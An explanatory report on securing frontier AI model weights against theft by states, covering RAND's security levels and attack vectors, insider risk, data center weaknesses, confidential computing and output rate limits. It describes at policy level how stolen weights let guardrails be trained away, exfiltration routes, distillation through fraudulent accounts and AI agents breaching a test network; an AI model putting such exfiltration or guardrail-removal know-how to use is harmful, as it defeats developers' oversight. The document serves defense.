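# Protecting frontier AI model weights from theft by states

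## Why stolen model weights undercut other AI safeguards

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them. Each weight sets how strongly one unit of a neural network affects another, and together the weights determine how the model responds to what a user types. A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, and its weights take up terabytes.

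Training produces the weights. The developer starts with random numbers, gives the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) and measures the error. A program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Thousands of specialized chips repeat this for weeks or months. A shorter round of training then teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones. These trained refusals are its guardrails. Using the finished model to produce an answer, called inference, takes far less computation than training, and the weights stay fixed.

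Most people use a frontier model through its developer's service. They send text to a data center, where the model runs, and receive only its answer, so the developer can log requests, block them, close an account or withdraw the model. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can do none of this. Some companies publish their weights on purpose, and these models are called open-weight models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private. How hard they should work to protect those weights from foreign intelligence services has become a question for AI governance.

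### Nevo's argument for putting weights first

Sella Nevo, who directs the Center on AI, Security, and Technology at RAND, a US policy research institute, is a prominent advocate of making the protection of model weights a priority. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, presents his argument. By then his team had spent more than a year on the problem and consulted about 30 specialists. Nevo said that source code, training data, algorithmic ideas and the public service also need protection, as does a model's integrity against tampering. His team began with the weights because the expensive ingredients of a model all end up in them.

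Nevo cited estimates from the time that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took $78 million and thousands of chip-years, and that Google's Gemini Ultra took nearly $200 million. GPT-4 was also rumored to have required more than ten terabytes of training data, in addition to refinements to the training method. A thief with the finished weights skips all of this, which Nevo valued at hundreds of millions of dollars at the least, not counting talent and infrastructure.

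*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites data from the research group Epoch AI suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. That total covers experiments and many models, so it is not the cost of a single set of weights, but it indicates the scale of what a rival would have to spend to match these companies legitimately.

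Running the model, by contrast, costs little. In 2024 Nevo put inference at under half a cent per 1,000 tokens and called the computing involved "negligible". A thief might also have to work out the model's exact architecture and would need some skill in machine learning, but he thought these small obstacles next to producing the weights. The price has since dropped further: Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. (A model that works for hours as an agent gets through far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, so the bill for a whole task need not have fallen as fast.)

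A developer monitors the use of its own service, so it cannot see what a thief does with a stolen model run elsewhere. Guardrails come from training, and whoever holds the weights can remove them with more training. After the weights of Meta's Llama model leaked in 2023, people found that its guardrails did not hold. Nevo concluded that once the weights are stolen, almost nothing prevents the thief from misusing the model.

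He feared biological misuse most. In 2024, he acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether language models could significantly help someone build a bioweapon. By July 2026, he was reporting tests in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* in which models came closer to synthesizing pathogens on their own.

Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model would go out of date within months. He said it depends on what the thief wants. He accepted that obsolescence matters when countries are competing for economic advantage, though a theft might still put the attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It hardly matters for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one. This seems right for biology. It is less clearly right for hacking, where a stolen model loses some of its value as defenders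 use newer models to find and repair the same flaws, but Nevo expects attackers to have the upper hand there in the near term.

### What a finding of danger is worth

When Nevo mentions evaluations in the interview, he treats these tests of what a model can do as the way to learn that a model is dangerous at all. He does not go as far as claiming that testing models for dangerous abilities, and limiting who can get the chips to build them, mean little while a state can steal the weights. He has since worked on evaluations with METR, an evaluation organization.

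Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 80,000 Hours' interview compilation *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) that a thief can use further training to undo whatever a developer did to make its system behave well. He said he would find it very hard to feel good about the situation if any state could trivially take a model and retrain it.

The claim that theft undercuts other safeguards is about half right for evaluations. Suppose a test shows that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The developer can strengthen the guardrails, watch for suspicious requests, restrict the service to vetted customers, or decline to release the model, but none of these responses would still work after a theft. The first three act only on the developer's own copy. An unreleased model can still be stolen, and IAPS notes that frontier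 developers run their most capable models internally for weeks before the public sees them.

A test showing that a model is dangerous can prompt its developer to strengthen security. This is part of the idea behind Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, a commitment to match safeguards to a model's dangers. Podcast host Rob Wiblin asked Nick Joseph of Anthropic what the company would do if no available security could keep out Russia or China. Joseph replied that it would never promise zero risk and would have to trade off security against productivity. He said it might be unable to train the model at all, and he hoped that by then clear evidence of danger would make the case for a pause. But a finished model can be tested only after its weights exist, so the developer has to protect them before it knows the result, based on tests of earlier models.

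A finding can also help people outside the developer. In the same compilation, Lennart Heim, who works on compute governance, described a colleague's proposal that a company disclose which software flaws its new system can exploit and release the system only once someone has fixed them. Such fixes protect against a stolen copy as well as a licensed one.

### Chips for training and chips for use

Compute governance aims to control AI through the chips and data centers it needs. Its main tool so far is US export controls that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nevo called the cost of computing for inference negligible, but he drew no conclusion about chip policy.

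Export controls make it hard for a rival to assemble the thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model. Stealing the weights makes that training run unnecessary, so theft completely defeats this part of the policy. The thief still needs chips for inference, and how many depends on the purpose. A one-terabyte model fits across 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Two ordinary servers can hold that many, and no export regime will keep two servers from a state. But a country that wants to use the model across its economy and armed forces, with millions of copies or conversations running at once, needs entire data centers.

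China is well behind in computing capacity. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that Horinger, in Inner Mongolia and one of the country's largest AI sites, has about 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated the site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and its chips from Huawei's sales over the period when the buildings opened. Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028, still about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

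According to the same article, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. That is roughly 690,000 H100 equivalents, excluding the older 910B, while Colossus 2 alone has more than a million. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of computing power is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Memory is a particular bottleneck because it has to hold the weights close to the processor during inference. Epoch AI expects Huawei's memory shortfall to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

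China can also use foreign chips, by smuggling them or, more importantly, by renting them. Stewart (2026) summarizes trade data in *The Epoch Brief* suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article in the Russian trade outlet ServerNews that summarizes South China Morning Post reporting, puts Chinese access to foreign cloud services at about 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Tighter US rules on rented computing would lower that forecast. A state might also hesitate to load stolen weights onto machines that a foreign company owns and can inspect.

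Chip controls therefore remain quite effective after a theft in limiting how widely a large state can use a stolen model, and they make it harder for that state to train a successor once the stolen one is outdated. But they do almost nothing against the threat that concerns Nevo, a small group with one destructive project. Security and compute governance also overlap at data centers. Heim proposed in the 80,000 Hours compilation that data centers should have to meet norms for physical and digital access, and Karnofsky suggested that any license to train frontier models should include a security requirement.

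### Other routes to the same abilities

Expensive protection for model weights is less worthwhile if a rival can get nearly the same abilities without stealing them. The most obvious alternative is open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (spring 2026), its second memo under that main title, puts the leading Chinese open-weight models about eight months behind the US frontier. It also cites a UK government assessment that frontier capabilities double every four months. On those figures, a stolen frontier model would be about two doublings ahead of those open-weight models.

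This objection makes Nevo's "years of advantage" look too generous for China in 2026, although the phrase may still fit a state with no strong developers of its own. It also means that guarding a dangerous model's weights only delays the spread of its abilities, unless open-weight developers stop short of the dangerous ones. Karnofsky would accept delay, arguing that if stealing the weights takes a state actor several more months, the developer may have a better system by the time the theft succeeds, and that a lot can happen in a few months with very powerful AI. The eight months are also measured from publicly known models, but a thief inside a company's network could take an unreleased one.

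Distillation narrows the gap further. A developer trains its own model to imitate another model's answers, and sometimes its intermediate reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence that Chinese companies were distilling their models on a large scale, against their terms of service. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and reported that one company, MiniMax, had redirected its effort to a new model within 24 hours of its release. Michigan Public (2026) reported that China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies and said that China attaches great importance to intellectual property.

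How much imitators gain from distillation is disputed. IAPS acknowledges that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many recent advances. Nevo thought in 2024 that a distilled copy would usually be worse than the original, and warned against relying on it. Distillation requires chips for training, which is why Anthropic maintains that export controls still constrain it. It also works only on models that outsiders can query. Stolen weights need no such training and could come from a model that has never been offered to customers.

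Rivals can also steal the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. In July 2026, a RAND team that included Nevo examined this problem in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They observe that such knowledge, unlike weights, generally cannot be isolated as a single digital object. It sits in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some of it can pass to a rival in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. The paper lists 44 ways of obtaining it. Protection against the most capable states could mean isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and restrictions on travel and remote work.

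A leaked insight may outlast any one model, since a rival can apply it to every model it trains afterwards. For a country with skilled engineers and plenty of chips, it could well be worth more than the weights. But the recipient still has to do the training, so it still faces the export controls that stealing the weights would avoid. The case for protecting weights first is therefore strongest against actors who could never train a frontier model themselves, and weaker against China, which has capable developers and several other ways to catch up. In both cases, protecting weights is more practical, because a company can restrict access to a definite file in a known set of places far more easily than it can stop its researchers from talking.

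### The public record of theft

When Nevo spoke in August 2024, he knew of two leaks of capable models. Neither is much evidence about defense against states, because in both cases someone with permission to hold the file passed it on, and the owner had not tried hard to prevent it. Meta's Llama was at or close to the frontier in 2023, but Meta was giving it to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. The other model, known as Miqu, belonged to the French company Mistral and resembled its mid-range product. It was posted online in early 2024 by a customer's employee, whom Mistral's chief executive called "overenthusiastic".

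By then, researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere had recovered one layer of OpenAI models' weights just by sending queries to the public service. Nevo knew of no case of anyone extracting a whole frontier model this way, and the experts his team consulted gave answers ranging from "trivial" to "mathematically impossible". The campaigns that US companies exposed in 2026 collected model outputs but did not take the weights.

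The argument for guarding weights against states rests on what states have done to other targets and on what the weights are worth. The lack of a public case of a state stealing model weights is less reassuring than it would be for ordinary crime, because an intelligence service that succeeds has good reason to keep it secret. In the SolarWinds operation, which Rodriguez and Harris discuss with Nevo, attackers thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service spent about 14 months inside US government departments and large technology companies before anyone noticed.

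## Choosing a security level and judging whether a company meets it

A developer that wants to protect its weights has to decide which attackers to keep out. An intelligence service can get past precautions that stop a hobbyist, and the stricter precautions that might stop it slow down everyone who works with the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Dan Lahav and four colleagues, offers a procedure for this choice. The developer picks the most capable attacker it wants to withstand, looks up which methods that attacker could realistically use, and compares its defenses with the measures listed for the corresponding security level.

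The procedure relies largely on expert opinion. The team interviewed 32 people (its conclusion says 31), including six national security officials, six prominent figures from the security industry and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. It also searched the literature for real attacks. The team listed an attack method if someone had demonstrably used it, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public. The experts then rated how feasible each method was, over several rounds and in workshops where they could debate. Most of them commented on fewer than half of the methods, so the ratings show roughly where opinion centered and are not statistical averages. The team overruled experts only when documented attacks contradicted them.

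### Five classes of attack

RAND classifies operations rather than the organizations behind them, because the same state may make a routine attempt on one company and use its full capabilities against another. It calls the classes operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). Each has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), the protection needed to defeat most operations of that class.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical case | Level | Attack methods that first become realistic |
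|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | SL1 | 10 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone | SL2 | 5 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee | SL3 | 14 |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Standard operation by a leading intelligence agency | SL4 | 8 |
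| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top priority of one of the most capable states | SL5 | 1 |

The budgets understate what states can do, because states also have legal cover, tools they have already paid for, and access to communications networks. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Insiders are in OC3, despite having little money or hacking skill, because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a crime syndicate.

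### How scores become requirements

The last column of the table comes from RAND's list of 38 attack vectors, which are ways of getting closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for example by finding a less secure copy. The fifth is specific to AI and includes distillation. The other four are unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, such as bribery or placing a spy among job applicants.

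Each class of attacker has a score from 1 to 5 for every vector, based on the chance that a single operation succeeds. A score of 1 means up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. The assumed victim is an average technology company with SL1 defenses, and success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily reaching them. Countermeasures to a vector start at the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1.

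Individual zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not know about or has not fixed, score 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 across the five classes. Defenses against them start at SL2 because OC2 is the first class with a score above 1. Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, score 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so defenses against them start at SL4. At that level, RAND asks for protection against the simplest emission attacks, and SL5 adds more advanced countermeasures.

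RAND says in its summary that only states can realistically use "about a dozen" of the attack vectors, but it gives the number as eight in the body, and its score table yields nine. Eight of the nine first score above 1 at OC4: planted backdoors, model extraction, side channels, evading physical access controls, penetrating hardware protections, armed break-ins, placed job candidates, and pressure through organizational leverage. The ninth, military takeover, scores above 1 only at OC5.

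By the same count, the largest group of new vectors appears at OC3, where bribery, extortion and direct physical access become realistic. A company that has secured only its computers is exposed to most of these. Almost no new vectors appear between OC4 and OC5, but some existing ones become more likely. The scores for an armed break-in and for getting into a network with no outside connection both rise from 2 to 4. The scoring rule therefore accounts for very little of what SL5 contains. Most of it came from the experts' judgment, and RAND says openly that it did not follow a strict formula.

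The cutoff is also generous to the defender because it treats a score of 1 as infeasible, though that score can mean a 20 percent chance of success. Even if the true chance is 10 percent, ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall risk, but its cutoff doesn't account for them. This matters most for cheap attacks that many people can try.

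### What each level adds

SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern cloud services sensibly, with multifactor authentication, regular updates and limited permissions. SL2 applies good industry practice everywhere. Weights stay on servers and off personal devices, a key management system holds the encryption keys, and outsiders test the defenses. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

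A company at SL3 plans for an attacker who already has some access or knowledge that the company did not expect. Staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company runs an insider threat program, sets decoys to expose intruders, checks its suppliers, and pays an elite outside team to attack it. It also needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

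At SL4, the company stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. It isolates the stored weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and adopts confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected environment. The company also vets its investors, occasionally tests employees' integrity, and lets the security team refuse compromises that other departments want. RAND asks for four independent layers of security because a state may hold many zero-days at once.

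SL5 has eight layers. The weights sit on a completely isolated network except when serving users, and nobody enters unsupervised. Hardware and software come from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers, and the people who handle sensitive material get personal protection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that developing the missing pieces might take around five years. It also judged that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

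RAND recommends getting one level working properly before paying for the next, unless a company has to climb several levels within a few years. In that case it should start early on the slow parts of the higher levels. For immediate action the team picked out eight measures, most of which it thought a company could carry out within about a year:

- write a security plan aimed specifically at theft of the weights;
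- centralize all copies on a limited number of monitored systems;
- reduce the number of people with authorized access;
- harden the interfaces through which people and programs use the model;
- set up an insider threat program;
- build several layers of defense;
- hire outside teams that can realistically imitate the relevant attackers;
- adopt confidential computing, the hardest of the eight.

### The arithmetic of trust

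In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nevo argued for cutting the number of people who can copy the weights. Suppose a company is 98 percent sure that each person with access is trustworthy. If 50 people have access, the chance that all of them are trustworthy is about 36 percent (0.98^50), which leaves a 64 percent chance of a leak. With ten people, the chance of a leak is about 18 percent.

The calculation assumes that each person's trustworthiness is independent of everyone else's, which is doubtful because colleagues share the same vetting, the same managers and sometimes the same grievances. If trustworthy people tend to work together, the chance of at least one leak is lower than 64 percent, but when leaks do happen, they could involve several people at once. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, which is illustrative. With 99.9 percent confidence in each person,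 the risk of at least one leak among 50 people is only about 5 percent.

The same arithmetic shows why SL3 requires joint approval. If copying the weights takes two people, a thief needs an accomplice. On Nevo's figures, the chance that a group contains at least two untrustworthy people is about 26 percent for a group of 50 and under 2 percent for a group of ten, and the two would still have to find each other. A company that needs to give more than ten people access can therefore get much of the benefit of a smaller group by requiring joint approval, provided that the approval system is hard to bypass.

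### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed much more deeply about defending against states. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. Measures that would hurt productivity and company culture were the most controversial.

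This disagreement limits how much anyone can conclude from the upper levels. The experts agreed more about which measures belong on the lists than about which ones protect the weights most. A company that has installed three-quarters of the SL4 measures therefore cannot know whether it has three-quarters of the protection or almost none, since a thief may need only one neglected route. RAND accordingly warns that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company that consistently falls short of the SL3 list probably lacks SL3 security, but one that implements every item may still have a gap.

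RAND also leaves open which level a given model needs. That depends on how dangerous the model is and whether similar abilities are already available elsewhere.

### What companies have promised

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks similar to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an August 2025 essay by Nevo, compared both with RAND's security levels. For a model that substantially increases someone's ability to cause a mass casualty event, DeepMind planned to raise its security to SL2. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo blamed these weak commitments on competition and on the fact that a company bears only part of the harm when someone steals or tampers with its model.

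The DeepMind plan looks weak by RAND's scores. SL2 is not meant to stop attackers above OC2, and 23 of the 38 vectors are realistic only for those attackers. But Nevo was criticizing the second versions of both frameworks, which reflect the companies' position in 2025, so his criticism may not apply to later revisions. A company's actual security may also be stronger or weaker than its published commitments.

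Anthropic made a more specific commitment in its 2025 policy, which required models above certain danger thresholds to be "highly protected against non-state attackers", a standard it called ASL-3. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed it. Anthropic's policy history (2026) includes a non-binding description, from October 2024, of the controls it planned. Many of them match RAND's SL3 list: approval by more than one person, research tools that give no direct access to the weights, an insider threat program, decoys that include fake weights, and outside teams simulating sophisticated attacks.

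ASL-3's scope was narrower than SL3's, however. Earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but a revision of May 14, 2025 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. RAND's OC3, the class of attackers SL3 is supposed to stop, explicitly includes a senior member of the research team. On paper, ASL-3 in 2025 therefore had many of SL3's security measures but did not cover all the same attackers, and it did not claim to stop states.

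Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by the end of May. The rewrite introduced published roadmaps of safety goals and regular risk reports, and it separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned in part that a single developer might be unable to meet the highest requirements, citing RAND's finding that SL5 was not yet possible. The finding supports that reasoning for SL5, but not for SL3 or SL4, which RAND never called impossible.

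Outside assessments of companies' security are less precise than the levels. In May 2024 RAND found that frontier companies had not comprehensively implemented its eight urgent measures. In August 2025 Nevo wrote that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against a top-priority state operation, and that the United States was years from being able to. Both assessments put the industry below SL5, but neither shows whether a particular company has reached SL3. Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defenses secret, so outsiders mostly judge by which attackers a company says it can stop and which it leaves out.

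### When AI does the hacking

RAND's classes measure an attack by the people, months and dollars it takes, and AI agents have made all three much less informative. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and that two OpenAI models compromised it without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

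Progress had been fast. In April, AISI had found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an easier 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

The test conditions favored the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. The lack of defenders matters a great deal for weight theft, because SL3 depends on people and software noticing an intruder, and terabytes of data are hard to move unnoticed. It is unclear how much the setup error helped. The fact that the safeguards were off is less reassuring, because whoever stole the model could run it without them.

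Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on actual software and hardware. The model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none rated Elite. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, but none that exploited a new kind of weakness. Attackers seem to be using AI mainly to do familiar things faster, which makes the routine work of SL2 more urgent.

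The classes are still valid as descriptions of capability. RAND defined OC3 as an operation comparable to ten professionals working for several months, and an AI system can be comparable to ten professionals without costing $1 million. But the budgets no longer indicate who can mount such an operation. An attack that costs $168 and runs for a day fits easily within the budget and time limits of OC1, the amateur class, yet RAND did not expect amateurs to break into a hardened company network.

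The scores need revising as well. RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and the five vectors specific to AI as likely to change very quickly, but not individual zero-days. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber, a threshold it defines partly by a model's ability to find and exploit zero-days in many hardened systems without human help. If such a model gives an amateur more than a 20 percent chance of success with a zero-day, RAND's rule moves the countermeasures from SL2 down to SL1.

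AI helps much less with bribing an engineer, breaking into a building or tapping a country's communications than it does with hacking. States therefore keep many of their advantages, even as hobbyists and criminals come closer to them in hacking. A company that chose SL3 in 2024 to keep out crime syndicates should not assume that the 2024 list of measures still keeps them out. It may need measures from higher levels, some of which have become easier to adopt. For example, RAND reserved the ability to discover zero-days in-house for SL4, but a security team can now look for flaws in its own network with the same AI models that help attackers.

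## Securing AI data centers, and who should pay for it

Developers train and run frontier models in data centers that hold up to hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and the weights have to be there in usable form. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, examines the security choices companies make when they plan, build and operate these sites. The authors consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and concluded that the sites now being built are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. Security features are simpler and cheaper to build in at the start than to add later. Shortages of energy and permits will also push many sites outside the West, where IAPS expects them to be especially vulnerable.

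The paper prioritizes weaknesses that are specific to AI hardware, require a state's capabilities to exploit, and leave responsibility spread across several vendors. One example is side-channel attacks. AI chips are probably poorly defended against them, but outside researchers can hardly check because the designs are secret. Another is tampering with equipment before installation, which can affect cables, cooling and power systems as well as chips. The third is exfiltration of the weights themselves.

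IAPS distinguishes three routes by which weights can leave a data center. The first is the main network, which carries ordinary traffic, and the second is covert channels, which were not designed to carry data. The third is the management network, which connects small processors built into every server so that administrators can restart or repair it remotely. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that these processors work independently of the server's operating system and can change the server's firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends guarding this network as one of the most sensitive in the building, since a break-in there can spread across a whole cluster. It also draws attention to checkpoints, which are portable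 copies of the model saved so that a long training run can resume after a failure.

IAPS recommends that Western governments write a security standard specifically for AI data centers, fund research on neglected defenses, share information about incidents and near misses with companies, and move the supply of key components out of China. It cites a significant breach at OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI did not notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government, which a company is poorly placed to judge alone.

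### Keeping the weights encrypted

Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit. The weak moment comes when a computer decrypts the weights to use them, because an intruder who is already on the machine can wait for that moment and copy them. Confidential computing is meant to remove this opportunity. Nevo explained the idea to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, and NVIDIA describes a similar sequence for its own chips:

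1. The weights sit in storage in encrypted form.
2. A protected environment, often on a separate chip, starts up and produces cryptographic proof of what software it is running. This step is called attestation.
3. If the proof is correct, the environment receives the decryption key. Nothing outside it ever holds the key.
4. Inside the environment, code that the company has checked and signed decrypts the weights and runs inference.
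5. The answer leaves and the decrypted weights stay. The environment will not run unsigned code, such as a program that prints out the weights.

Nevo found people across the industry surprisingly united in their enthusiasm for this, and he expected it to slow models down very little once the hardware was ready. But he warned that it is not a complete solution. It does not prevent distillation or misuse of the model through its normal interface. It does not stop a skilled attacker who has long physical access or who altered the hardware before delivery, and it needs extra measures against side channels. The company still has to trust the people who set the system up and sign the code.

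In 2024 Nvidia's H100 was the only AI chip with this feature, and it was not designed to resist physical attacks. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips also have the feature, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial chipmakers still do not design against physical attacks. It adds that Blackwell relies on a protected environment in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, when the AI chip should control both itself. Current systems also cannot stop an attacker from combining individually approved operations to leak data. Chipmakers have to include such protections in the design before manufacturing starts, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to ask for them years earlier.

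Today's confidential computing is therefore most useful against network intrusions. A company that relies on it in a rented data center still depends on the owner for physical security.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The other main defense relies on the weights being large. Nevo proposed letting researchers run any code they like on a secure server, as long as the server outputs no more than about 100 bits per second. The limit has to cover all output because a thief could disguise the weights as something else.

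A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits. Copying it out of a data center would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 2,500 years at 100 bits per second. Nevo noted that models still work reasonably well with only four of every 16 bits, so a thief could compress the model and cut the 2,500 years to around 630. If a thousand researchers each had a separate allowance of 100 bits per second and an attacker controlled all of them, stealing the compressed model would take under eight months. A company therefore needs to cap the total transfer rate as well as each user's.

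Output is much harder to limit for a public service, so output limits protect a popular product far less than they protect research access. Suppose a developer sends its customers 16 megabits of text per second, or roughly 500,000 tokens. At that rate, the output would match the size of the whole model in about six days. To steal the weights that quickly, an attacker would have to take over every answer, and customers would notice. But an attacker who controlled one percent of the traffic could do it in about 19 months, or five months if the model were compressed.

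Even for research, the experts disagreed about how much restriction is workable. Some employees of AI companies complained to Nevo's team about having to use only pre-approved code, and Nevo proposed output limits partly in response. These limits can also be inconvenient, since a single chart sent as an image uses many bits. Nevo suggested sending only the numbers and drawing the chart on the researcher's computer, and he argued that people cannot take in more than 100 bits per second anyway. Some interviewees said that certain interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, requires free access to large parts of the weights, but others disagreed. For such cases, Nevo suggested an isolated room where researchers can do whatever they want but cannot take data out.

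His point about human attention is out of date. AI agents now do much of the research at leading companies, and 100 bits per second allows only about three tokens of uncompressed text per second, far too slow for an agent that writes code. Thiergart and colleagues address this by tying the limit to the model's size and reducing what needs to cross the boundary. For example, the protected model might discard its intermediate reasoning or send out only a high-level plan for a less capable model to carry out. They acknowledge that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the output a company needs, and they have not yet settled on a number.

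### Three designs from 2026

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security staff from frontier AI companies. They dated the first draft March 2026 and released it more widely in May. The standard is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organizations already follow. The Foundation for American Innovation had recommended the same approach in February, after finding that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training.

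The draft confines all work on the most sensitive models to a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves" on that network. Each enclave is inside a single building and has hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Only tested and signed code runs there, and nobody can write and try out code interactively. The rooms follow US rules for handling intelligence secrets, with interlocking doors, no wireless devices, and shielding against stray signals. Two authorized people must be present at all times.

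These rules would slow research considerably, although the draft allows quicker experiments outside the enclaves. They also rule out serving the public from the protected network, which RAND's 2024 version of SL5 allowed as an exception. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable use of frontier models to be research inside the company, so they consider this less of a sacrifice than it would once have been. A company that also sold access to the same model would need a copy outside that network, and thieves would target that copy.

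Training across several sites is the largest technical problem the draft leaves unsolved. Developers increasingly want to train this way because no single site has enough power. The sites have to keep exchanging updates, each of which can be about as large as the model, so a connection slow enough to stop theft is also too slow for training. The draft proposes that staff carry large transfers between buildings on encrypted drives, but it acknowledges that this may make such training infeasible and offers daily deliveries only as a speculative idea. It also leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data.

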